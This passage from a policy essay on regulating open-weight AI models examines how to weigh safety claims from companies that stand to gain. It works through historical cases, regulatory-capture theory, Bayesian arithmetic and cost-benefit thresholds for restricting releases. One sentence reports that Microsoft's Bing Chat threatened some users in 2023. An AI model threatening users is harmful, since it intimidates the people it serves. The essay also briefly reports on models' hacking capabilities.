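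The FBI made a different kind of mistake when it argued that encryption was keeping it out of suspects' phones. In January 2018, its director, Christopher Wray, said agents had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the previous year despite having legal authority to search them. The FBI wanted technology companies to give it a way in. Its figure made the problem look large, and few outsiders could check it.

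In May 2018, the FBI admitted that the number was wrong. It had counted some phones more than once because it drew on three databases. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, and that one internal estimate was about 1,200. If that estimate was right, the FBI had overstated the total more than sixfold.

The FBI's figure of 7,775 locked phones was mistaken. The error helped the FBI's case, but a double count is not proof of dishonesty, and the FBI found and corrected it itself. Even 1,200 locked phones could include evidence from serious crimes. Congress did not pass a new law, but it might have judged the benefit of one differently if it helped with 1,200 phones instead of 7,775, especially since the law could weaken security for everyone else.

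### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In March 2026, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products an adversary might use for sabotage or spying. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors, and rival AI companies stood to gain that business.

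Later that month, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that officials had probably been punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, which would make the security reason a pretext. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Both courts ruled at an early stage, so later decisions may have changed the outcome.

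### DuPont and the ozone layer

A company can profit from a warning that turns out to be right. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, defended its product for years by arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify broad restrictions.

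In 1986, DuPont changed its position and supported international limits on CFCs. It had been researching substitutes, which would cost more than CFCs and so would sell widely only if governments restricted CFCs. It was also better placed than many smaller producers to develop them. DuPont therefore had a clear commercial reason to want a worldwide rule, though historians disagree about how much this influenced its decision.

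The evidence against CFCs did not depend on DuPont. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, researchers flew instruments through the affected air and found that ozone fell sharply where a chlorine compound formed from CFCs was abundant. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and they later strengthened it to require a near-complete phase-out. The ozone layer is now recovering slowly.

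Someone who judged the claim by DuPont's interest would have rejected it in 1986, just as the evidence was becoming strong. The same person might reasonably have distrusted DuPont ten years earlier, when the chemistry was the same but the company had the opposite interest and was stressing the uncertainty.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the largest version. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. The announcement brought the company a lot of publicity, and some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

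OpenAI supported its warning with samples of convincing text, which showed what GPT-2 could write but not that anyone would misuse it. The company released larger versions in stages and worked with outside researchers to look for harm. In August, two computer science graduates used about $50,000 worth of computing to recreate a model the same size as the withheld one. OpenAI released its own in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

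The warning about GPT-2 was therefore largely unconfirmed. It may have been partly right, since OpenAI could not see what people did with copies on their own computers. People later used more capable models for scams and propaganda, but that doesn't show that GPT-2 was dangerous in 2019. There is no good evidence that OpenAI's stated reason was false. It published the full model after nine months, as a company might if it had been worried and then changed its mind.

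### What famous cases can't show

The cases differ in how long it took to settle the main claim, and in who settled it.

| Claim | Verdict | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hush-A-Phone injured the telephone system | Unsupported | An appeals court reviewed the FCC's findings | Nearly 8 years from the complaint |
| The network needed AT&T's boxes | Pretextual, according to a jury | An FCC inquiry, then a trial | 7 years for the inquiry, 13 for the verdict |
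| Independent repair endangers customers | Mostly unsupported | A regulator asked manufacturers for evidence | 22 months from the workshop |
| Apple's limits on links protected users | Pretextual | A judge obtained internal documents | 15 months from the new rules |
| Export controls would contain strong encryption | Mistaken | The software spread anyway | About 9 years from PGP's release to the new rules |
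| The FBI could not open 7,775 phones | Mistaken | The FBI checked its count | 4 months from the speech |
| CFCs destroy ozone | Correct | Scientists measured the atmosphere | 13 years from the first warning |
| GPT-2 was too dangerous to release | Largely unconfirmed | OpenAI looked for misuse and found little | 9 months |

Courts established pretext in the AT&T and Apple cases after rivals with plenty of money sued. A small competitor might not have been able to pay for years of litigation, so its case would be missing from the table. Pretext may therefore be more common than it appears from the known cases.

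Pretext may also be less common than it appears from these cases. People are more likely to remember a security claim that a court exposed as an excuse than a company's correct warning about a faulty plug. Writers who want to illustrate pretext also look for examples of it, and the cases here were chosen that way.

Famous cases can make pretextual security claims seem more common than they are. Suppose companies make 1,000 security claims against their rivals, and 50 are pretextual. Ten of the 50 become famous because a court exposes them, while only five of the 950 sincere claims become famous. Two-thirds of the famous claims are then pretextual, compared with 5% of all claims.

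Famous cases don't show how often companies use security as a pretext, so a policymaker can't use them to estimate the chance that a company's warning about open weights is insincere. To find out how often they do, researchers would have to start with a complete list of claims, such as every security objection that companies filed with one regulator over ten years, and investigate each one. Even then, they would miss some pretexts unless they could see the companies' internal documents.

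## Weighing claims from parties who stand to gain

Suppose a locksmith tells a shopkeeper that her lock is easy to pick and offers to sell her a better one. He may be right even though he would profit from the sale. But he might say the same about a good lock, so his word alone is a poor reason to buy. The shopkeeper can ask him to pick the lock in front of her, or pay someone who doesn't sell locks to try.

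Policymakers have the same problem with open weights, because many of the people who know most about AI models also sell them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, describes how officials who lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies for it. This makes regulatory capture more likely, where an industry uses its influence to obtain rules that serve it at the public's expense. Ignoring the companies wouldn't solve the problem, because officials would lose much of the available technical knowledge.

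### Why companies ask for regulation

The economist Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that companies often want regulation, that industries usually acquire it, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, fix prices, or act on related products. Stigler expected established firms to prefer limits on competitors over cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash.

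In his example of related products, butter producers gain if the government suppresses margarine, which replaces butter, or encourages bread, which people eat with butter. A free open-weight model is like margarine to a company that sells access to a closed model, but more like bread to a chip maker, since wider use of open models could increase chip sales, as Shepard noted of Nvidia.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be stricter where railways carried freight over short distances, because trucks could compete best there. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern for the roads can't easily explain that difference, because a truck with a given load does the same damage per mile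 however many stations it serves.

The national pattern is weaker evidence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that states with long rail journeys may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. They also object that Stigler assumed, without showing it, that private and public interests conflict, though a rule can serve both.

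Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* gives the best-known account of how the two interests combine. Yandle had joined a federal price-monitoring council in 1976, expecting to help companies by opposing costly rules, but found that some companies feared he would succeed. In 1983, as executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, he compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close.

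Bootleggers profit when the law bans Sunday alcohol sales. That is a reason to check whether the ban reduces drinking or just sends drinkers to the bootleggers, but it doesn't show whether Sunday drinking is harmful.

Both sides of the open-weights dispute include people concerned about the public good and companies that stand to profit. Biosecurity researchers who fear a pandemic share some of their arguments with companies that sell closed models. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that dissidents need models they can run without a company seeing their plans. Alex Gladstein, who wrote it, trains activists to use AI, and his conclusion also suits chip makers. If a policymaker dismissed the researchers' concerns because Anthropic might profit, the same reasoning would rule out the dissidents' concerns, since Nvidia might profit from those.

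Even a rule that protects the public can favour incumbents. Conversable Economist (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective than small ones, and many small American banks closed because of the cost of the safety rules that followed the financial crisis. Officials who write a testing rule for AI models therefore have to estimate how much harm it prevents and how many small developers it drives out.

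### What research has found about AI companies

Most research on influence over AI policy describes companies trying to weaken rules. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in government, universities and civil society for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought AI developers were not yet trying to do this because their products were not yet commercially successful.

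That reason no longer holds, because by July 2026 Anthropic was selling Fable 5 at more than three times the price of Kimi K3 and so had a valuable business to protect. The interviews are still useful for showing how companies exert influence. In 15 of the 17, experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others. In nine, they mentioned companies' control over information that officials need.

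Wei and colleagues also warn against calling every successful lobbying effort capture. They count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had reached the point of capture. They add that accusations of capture can also be self-serving. Their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz and the head of Hugging Face, who both later signed the July letter.

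For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues read 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of 27 tactics, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks. The most common argument in defence of these tactics, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Supporters of open weights often make that argument, while closed developers more often warn of danger, so these findings are no reason to suspect only one side.

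The total of 249 doesn't measure how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues don't claim that it does. They drew 25 of the 100 articles from a collection about capture. Two people read each article separately and initially chose exactly the same tactics for only 21. They settled their differences by discussion, but people with other views of the industry might have settled them differently.

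A study of what companies submit to regulators is more directly useful. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations related to AI. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

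A division of labour may explain some of this gap, since trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses. The number of citations also doesn't measure their quality. But an official who receives a business's warning about open weights should expect to need to ask for the evidence behind it.

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than others do, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups, the largest category. Officials should therefore check whose research a campaign group cites, just as they would for a company.

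### How far an interested party's word should move a belief

Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 10% chance that a new open-weight model would cause serious harm. A company that sells a competing closed model then warns of such harm. The company would give this warning 95% of the time if the harm were real, and 80% of the time if it were not, because restrictions on the open model would help the company's own sales.

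Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be harmful and the company would warn about 95 of them. It would also warn about 720 of the 900 harmless ones. The share of its warnings that are right is

95 / (95 + 720) ≈ 11.7%.

The warning therefore raises the policymaker's belief from 10% to about 12%. It is weak evidence because the company warns about most harmless models as well as nearly every harmful one.

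A statement against the speaker's interest can be much stronger evidence than one that serves it. Suppose the new model's developer would lose customers by warning of serious harm, so it would warn only 20% of the time if the harm were real and 2% of the time if it were not. If each company must either warn of harm or deny it, there are four possible statements.

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if the harm is real | Chance of hearing it if it is not | A 10% belief becomes |
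|---|---|---|---|
| The closed competitor warns of harm | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| The closed competitor denies harm | 5% | 20% | 3% |
| The model's developer warns of harm | 20% | 2% | 53% |
| The model's developer denies harm | 80% | 98% | 8% |

The policymaker's mind changes a great deal after the two statements that go against the speaker's interests, but barely after the two that serve them. All these percentages are invented. To estimate real ones, a policymaker could look up how often a company has warned about competitors' products that later proved harmless, and whether it has ever warned about its own.

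Repeated warnings add less evidence than they appear to. If five closed-model companies gave the warning independently, the 10% belief would rise to about 21%. But companies read the same reports and sometimes plan their statements together, and a second company that repeats the first adds no evidence. The same is true of the more than 270 names on the July 2026 letter.

Test results can be much stronger evidence than a company's word, provided the company doesn't choose which ones to publish. Suppose a harmful model fails a certain safety test 90% of the time, and a harmless model fails it 10% of the time. If a policymaker initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is harmful, a failure on a single test raises that to 50%. But if the company ran ten such independent tests and would have published any failure, even a harmless model had a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of failing at least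 one. Learning that the model failed at least one test then raises the policymaker's estimate only to about 15%. A policymaker should therefore ask how many tests the company ran.

A policymaker doesn't need this arithmetic for an argument they can check. If a company points out that nobody can recall released weights, its interest in saying so is irrelevant, because anyone can see that it is true.

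### The July 2026 statements

Dario Amodei has warned that open weights may carry more risk than closed models. This claim serves his company, Anthropic, so unless new measurements support it, it should change a policymaker's view only slightly. He has also said that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies but do nothing about misuse. That remark deserves more weight because Anthropic is one of the companies the ban would protect.

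Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 50% chance that a ban on releasing open model weights would fail to reduce misuse. Then the head of Anthropic, a closed-model company, says it would fail. If the head of such a company would say this 40% of the time when it was true and 15% of the time when it was false, the remark raises the policymaker's estimate to 73%. The 15% allows for the remark's value to Anthropic's reputation, since people had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. The policymaker can also directly check the argument that criminals would ignore a ban.

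The remark is evidence about one kind of ban. It doesn't show that open weights are safe, or that Amodei's other requests are free of self-interest. Masnick (2026) argues in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that those requests would take away what makes open models good. Tighter chip controls, for instance, would make it harder for Moonshot to train a successor to K3.

Two other points in the Anthropic post go against the company's interest. Amodei ranked misuse second, behind the danger of authoritarian governments building stronger models than the United States, and he said that whether the models were open was irrelevant to that danger. He also mentioned research, some of it by Anthropic, that might make open-weight models safer. Both points weaken the case for restricting open weights in particular, and they should count for more than his warnings.

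The letter's signatories need the same scrutiny. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported. That may well be true, but Nvidia and Hugging Face would probably have said it even if it weren't. The signatories also admitted that open weights carry real risks, which went against their interest, but the admission was too general to do them much harm. An admission that a particular model had helped with a particular attack would be stronger evidence.

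OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models, so their signatures look more informative than Nvidia's. But Masnick reports that they reconsidered after their absence drew attention, which suggests they may have signed partly to avoid criticism. Gladstein also writes that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face. Policymakers who hear from both companies are therefore now hearing from a single commercial interest.

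### Tests from competition and trade law

Courts and trade panels have long judged safety claims from people who stand to gain. Their tests rarely require proof of what someone was thinking.

American antitrust courts judge many restrictions on competition in three steps, which the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The challenger must first show that the restriction substantially harms competition. The company must then show that it has a legitimate benefit for competition. If the company does so, the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive measure would achieve the same benefit.

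An engineers' association forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. A closed-model company that says AI is safe only in the hands of a few developers is making a similar argument.

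But antitrust law can't stop the company from taking that argument to the government. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled that railways had not broken antitrust law by campaigning for laws against truckers, even if they wanted to destroy their competitors. Policymakers therefore have to ask the questions a court would ask themselves, especially whether a less restrictive rule would work.

The three steps are also too slow for model weights. A court can end a wrongful restriction on telephones years later and award damages, but a wrongful restriction on a model can destroy most of its commercial value in months, as newer models overtake it. If a court wrongly allows a release, nobody can recall the weights.

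World Trade Organization rules let governments block imports to protect people, animals or plants from disease and contaminated food. A government must base the measure on a risk assessment and sufficient scientific evidence, and restrict trade no more than necessary. If the evidence is insufficient, it can act provisionally on what it knows, but must then seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

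Canada used WTO rules to challenge Australia's ban on uncooked Canadian salmon, which was meant to keep out fish diseases. Australia still allowed imports of live ornamental fish and herring for bait, which posed at least as great a risk. In 1998, the WTO's appeals body ruled against Australia and treated the inconsistency as a sign of a disguised restriction on trade. By the same reasoning, a government that banned a Chinese open-weight model as a biological danger but allowed an equally capable American one would need to explain the difference.

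These rules don't cover software, and their provisional measures depend on a government being able to keep the danger out while it gathers evidence. Inspectors can stop the next shipment of salmon at the border, but they can't stop people from copying a model that has already been published. A provisional hold therefore makes most sense before a developer publishes weights. Afterwards, it still limits what law-abiding companies do but has little effect on criminals.

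WTO members can also break trade rules to protect their "essential security interests", for example in wartime or another emergency in international relations. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russia to reach Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia replied that only it could judge its own security needs.

The panel disagreed but still ruled for Russia. It held that a panel can decide for itself whether an emergency exists, and that political or economic differences alone do not amount to one. A government may define its own security interests, but must do so in good faith. It must explain them clearly enough to show that they are genuine, and in more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict. The measure must also be a plausible way of protecting those interests. Russia met these requirements easily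 because its relations with Ukraine had broken down so badly.

A government can fail this test. In 2020, a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could cut ties with Qatar for security reasons, but found no plausible connection between those reasons and its failure to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari sports broadcasts.

For open weights, the plausibility requirement is a useful minimum. It would exclude a rule unrelated to the danger, but not one that was merely unnecessary. The test also applies to the government's good faith, not the company's, so a measure might pass even if officials had sincerely adopted a warning that the company knew to be false.

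### A checklist for interested sources

A policymaker can put five questions to anyone who stands to gain from a claim about open weights, whichever side they are on.

1. **Does the rule fit the harm?** If the claimed harm is that criminals will use a model to write attack code, a ban on its use by banks is a poor fit. If the claim is that open models help defenders, the claimant should be able to name defenders who needed the weights and couldn't have used a closed model.

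2. **Would the claimant accept the same rule?** Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months, public reports and penalties for companies that failed to comply. Support for a rule that binds the supporter is more credible than a demand for limits on others. But Peltzman's point still applies, since a company with a large compliance staff may welcome costs that would ruin a smaller competitor.

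3. **Are the data open?** The claimant should publish the number of tests, the failures as well as the successes, and the settings. "Our model is safe" and "their model is dangerous" are both only testimony until others can see the results.

4. **Can a disinterested body repeat the test?** Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test on open weights. A comparison with a closed model is harder, because its developer has to give the testers access and switch off the filters. Government testers may have interests too, for example in making a foreign competitor look weak, so two institutes in different countries are better than one.

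5. **Who paid for the work?** Funding from a chip maker, a closed-model company or a campaigning foundation doesn't make a result wrong, but it shows where to look for bias. The reader can check whether the researchers fixed their main measure in advance, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial, and whether the funder could have stopped publication.

Companies can reasonably object to publishing some of the details the third question covers. If a test shows that a model can guide someone through making a dangerous virus, publishing the full transcript would help people who want to make one. But the company can usually withhold the instructions and still publish the number of participants, the scoring method, the scores and the comparison group. For a software flaw, it can publish the details once most users have installed the fix.

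Government institutes can check evidence the public can't see. AISI and CAISI published scores for Kimi K3's hacking ability without publishing the attacks. A company that withholds a biological result could give such an institute the full record and let it repeat the test in secret. Outside experts with security clearance could then review the institute's work, much as the National Research Council's committee reviewed the secret evidence on encryption.

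An institute that depends on companies for access to their models may hesitate to embarrass them. Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies also use safety techniques and evaluation frameworks to influence the law. Secrecy makes both problems harder for outsiders to detect. An institute can reduce them by choosing its own tests and publishing its conclusions without the company's approval.

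If a company says a finding is too dangerous to show even to a government institute with the right clearance, a policymaker should give the finding no more weight than the company's unsupported word.

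## Matching the proof required to the restriction proposed

A policymaker who has checked the evidence and allowed for the interests behind it still has to decide whether it is strong enough to act on, and that depends on the action. A city engineer who suspects a crack in a bridge can order an inspection on a hunch, but needs stronger evidence to close the bridge and even stronger evidence to demolish it.

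A government that restricts an open-weight release on weak evidence may deprive hospitals, researchers and small companies of a harmless model. If it waits for strong evidence, the weights may spread before that evidence arrives, and nobody can recall them. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the evidence dilemma.

### The case for evidence first

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce, and only if the evidence reaches a minimum level of confidence.

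Its best argument is that precautionary rules burden open developers more than closed ones. A closed developer can meet a licence condition or a vague duty of care by adding filters and banning users. An open developer can't control the copies people download, so it may be able to comply only by not publishing. If many governments adopt such rules because of speculative risks, every business that needs a capable model will have to rent one from a few large companies.

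The commentary also points out that people outside the AI industry can often stop the harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can repair flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. Where these defences work, restricting weights adds less protection.

The commentary's August 2025 claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" is now out of date. A year later, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000. That doesn't refute the argument for requiring a minimum level of evidence, but it brings the evidence closer to any reasonable minimum. Because the commentary doesn't specify a minimum, opponents of a restriction can raise it whenever new evidence gets close.

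### How a demand for evidence can cause delay

The opposite worry is that governments will keep waiting while the danger grows. Özcan warns in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that without much better standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that industries have often called for more evidence in order to postpone regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies did this for years. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

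Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. And an unprecedented disaster leaves no record until it happens, as when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on its tenth mission after completing nine.

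In the Challenger example, engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights and warned about them, so managers had evidence of danger even though nobody had yet died. A policymaker should likewise count a worrying test result as evidence without waiting for victims, but the example doesn't justify acting without any evidence.

The tobacco comparison has the same weakness as the famous cases of pretext, because people forget the alarms that further research showed to be false. A policymaker can test whether a demand for evidence is sincere by asking what evidence would be enough and whether the person demanding it supports collecting it. A company fails this test if it asks for proof of harm while opposing outside testing and incident reporting. AI Frontiers' commentary mostly passes, because it would accept, if necessary, a rule requiring frontier developers to get an outside evaluation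 before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for releasing the model.

### Rules that produce evidence

Governments can require information without restricting any release, so they don't have to choose between a ban and doing nothing. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule would improve that understanding.

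Casper and colleagues list 15 measures, which include requiring developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, pay for outside assessments and report serious incidents. The law would also protect employees who reveal violations. Casper and colleagues doubt that voluntary disclosure can replace these duties, because lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later cite in court. If every developer has to keep such records, and courts can compare them, a company has more reason to look for dangers and deal with them.

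California's recent history illustrates the distinction. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass casualties, arguing that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. A year later, he signed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

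Process rules have limits. Casper and colleagues consider the cost of registration negligible, but an outside assessment can be expensive for a small developer. A compulsory test also becomes a substantive rule if the developer can't release a model that fails. Incident reports from developers will miss much of the misuse of open-weight models, so a government would also need reports from hosting companies, model hubs and police.

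A government can also announce in advance how it will respond to particular test results. People who disagree about whether a dangerous result will ever appear may still agree on what to do if it does.

### A rule for deciding

Let p be the chance that a harm occurs if the government does nothing, and H the size of that harm in dollars. The expected harm is then p × H. A restriction would prevent some share of it, e, so the restriction saves p × H × e on average. It also has a cost, C, which includes the benefits that people lose, and society pays this whether or not the harm would have happened. The government should therefore restrict when

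p × H × e > C, or equivalently when p > C / (H × e).

Suppose the harm is $500 billion. The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at roughly $13 million, so this is equivalent to about 38,000 deaths. Suppose also that blocking a release costs $2 billion and would prevent 20% of the expected harm. The threshold for p is

2 / (500 × 0.20) = 2%.

If another developer is about to release an equally capable model, attackers will use that one instead, and blocking the first release might prevent only 2% of the harm. The threshold is then

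2 / (500 × 0.02) = 20%.

The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but the government needs a ten times higher chance of disaster to justify blocking it in the second.

| Share of the harm that blocking would prevent | Chance of the harm needed to justify blocking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 0.4% | 100% |

If blocking a model's release would prevent less than 0.4% of the harm, the losses from blocking it outweigh the benefits even if the disaster is certain. People can therefore agree that blocking a release would be a waste even if they disagree about how dangerous the model is.

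A threshold of 2% is far below "more likely than not", so someone who opposes a restriction because nobody has proved the model will cause a disaster is asking for much more proof than the rule requires. But supporters still have to show that the chance is 2% and not 0.02%, which a plausible story about how a disaster could happen can't establish.

### Estimating how much a restriction would prevent

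The choice of baseline affects e. In the ransomware example, attackers succeed in 3.5% of attempts with the new open-weight model and 3% with the last one. Blocking the new model therefore prevents at most 0.5 / 3.5, or 14%, of successful attacks. Someone who wrongly used web search as the baseline would put the share at 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%. With H and C as before, that error would lower the threshold from 2.8% to 0.56%.

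An analyst should account for attackers' alternatives only once. If p is the total chance of the harm, the alternatives reduce e. If p is only the extra chance that this release creates, it already accounts for the alternatives, and reducing e as well makes the restriction look less useful than it is.

Enforcement affects e too. Opponents of bans argue that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so only law-abiding users would obey. MacCarthy replies that attackers still need somewhere to download a model and somewhere to run it, and that a US ban can reach Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies. This argument is more convincing for a model like Kimi K3, which needs rented chips, than for an image generator that runs on a laptop. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach hosts and customers abroad, and suggests international cooperation, particularly with China.

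A restriction that only slows attackers down may still be useful. According to Just Security, for example, export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when open-weight releases and foreign developers spread new techniques worldwide. The delay helps only if defenders use it, for instance to repair software that the model could attack.

If a model helps defenders more than attackers, e is negative. Blocking the model then increases the expected harm, and no value of p can justify it. An analyst can subtract the defenders' loss from e or add it to C, but shouldn't do both.

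### When waiting is worth the cost

A government has a reason to delay a release if it is likely to learn something in the meantime that would change its decision, because it can end the delay later but nobody can undo the release.

Suppose blocking would prevent 20% of a $500 billion harm, and the best current estimate of p is 1.5%. Blocking would save $1.5 billion on average and cost $2 billion, so the government should allow the release. But suppose a three-month test could show whether the model is dangerous. The 1.5% estimate is an average over a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, with p at 12%, and a 90% chance that it isn't, with p at about 0.33%.

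If the test shows that the model is dangerous, blocking it has a net benefit of

0.12 × $500 billion × 0.20 − $2 billion = $10 billion.

There is a one in ten chance of this result, so the test is worth $1 billion on average. The government should hold the release if the test and the three-month delay together cost less than that, even though it shouldn't block the model permanently on present evidence. A real test would sometimes be wrong, so it would be worth less.

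The whole benefit disappears if a rival publishes an equally capable model during the three months. Blocking would then prevent only 2% of the harm. Even if p were 12%, blocking would save $1.2 billion and cost $2 billion, so the government would allow the release whatever the test showed.

Some questions also take too long to answer to justify delaying a release. Detecting a half-point rise in attackers' success rate, for example, would require a very large uplift study. Delays can do permanent damage too, because a small developer may run out of money before it is allowed to publish. Irreversibility is therefore a good argument for a short delay to answer a specific question, but not for an indefinite hold.

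### Disputed numbers

Experts often disagree widely about p. If their estimates run from 0.1% to 10% and the threshold is 2%, each side can use the rule to support its own position. If the threshold is 20%, even the most worried expert's estimate is too low to justify blocking. It helps to calculate the threshold first, because the disagreement may not affect the decision.

The size of the harm is just as uncertain. If the harm is a pandemic costing $5 trillion instead of $500 billion, and blocking would prevent 20% of it, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.2%. Someone who assumes a large enough disaster can justify almost any restriction, including one on closed models. But p has to be the chance of a disaster of that size. Multiplying the chance of a small outbreak by the cost of a global pandemic greatly exaggerates the expected harm.

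AI Frontiers' commentary argues that regulators should consider how much confidence an estimate deserves, as well as how high it is. The rule gives the same answer for a 3% estimate based on a thousand past cases as for a 3% guess. But further testing is more likely to change the guess, which strengthens the case for a delay over a ban. The guess is also more likely to reflect the interests of whoever made it, though neither problem is a reason to treat the risk as zero.

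The rule leaves out who gains and who loses. It would approve a restriction that ruined a few small developers if it saved others slightly more. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $500 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $5 billion, whereas many people would pay extra to avoid the catastrophe. How much weight to give these concerns is a political choice, and a policymaker who departs from the rule because of them should state by how much.

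### A ladder of restrictions

Cheaper measures need less evidence to justify them. Suppose a reporting requirement costs $20 million and prevents 1% of a $500 billion harm by giving defenders earlier warning. The requirement is worth having if the probability of that harm, p, is above 0.4%, even though it prevents far less harm than blocking the release would. A government can therefore start with mild measures and move to stricter ones as the evidence improves.

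| Measure | Evidence it needs | When it should end |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of test results and incidents | A plausible way for models of this kind to cause serious harm | Review every two years, dropping reports that nobody uses |
| Compulsory testing before release | Signs that the model may be more capable than existing open-weight models in a dangerous field | Annual review of which models need testing |
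| Delay of weeks or a few months | A worrying test result, and a test or repair that someone can finish in that time | Automatic expiry on a fixed date |
| Staged access, with weights only for approved users | Independent tests showing a large increase over the best open-weight model, and evidence that likely attackers could use it | Expiry after six months unless the government renews it |
| Ban on publishing the weights | Strong evidence of a large marginal risk, that a ban would prevent much of it, and that milder measures would not | Annual renewal, and immediate review if an equally capable model appears |

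The time limits are suggestions. They are short because evidence about AI goes out of date in months. The government should have to justify each renewal. Otherwise, a restriction could outlast its reason because nobody with influence had an interest in removing it.

The evidence for a ban has to show how much the ban would reduce harm, as well as how dangerous the model is. Supporters usually concentrate on the danger, but the same model can justify a ban when it is the only one of its kind and not when three others are available. However, if a ban is lifted whenever an equally capable model appears, one careless developer can free all the others from the restriction, and small increases in risk can compound. A review should therefore also consider the total increase in risk.

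A delay needs a purpose, such as the outside testing that Z.AI arranged before it published GLM-5.3's weights. If no test or repair is planned, the government will face the same decision when the delay ends.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes a staged approach in which rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety determine how open each release can be. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the best access to its own model before release. But no test can prove a model safe, so this rule is workable only if "demonstrated safety" means passing specific tests that the developer knows in advance.

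The burden of proof also affects competition. An open-weight developer would be in the same unfair position as the Hush-A-Phone's maker if it needed approval before release and companies with closed models did not.

### The 2024 plan to collect evidence, evaluate it and act

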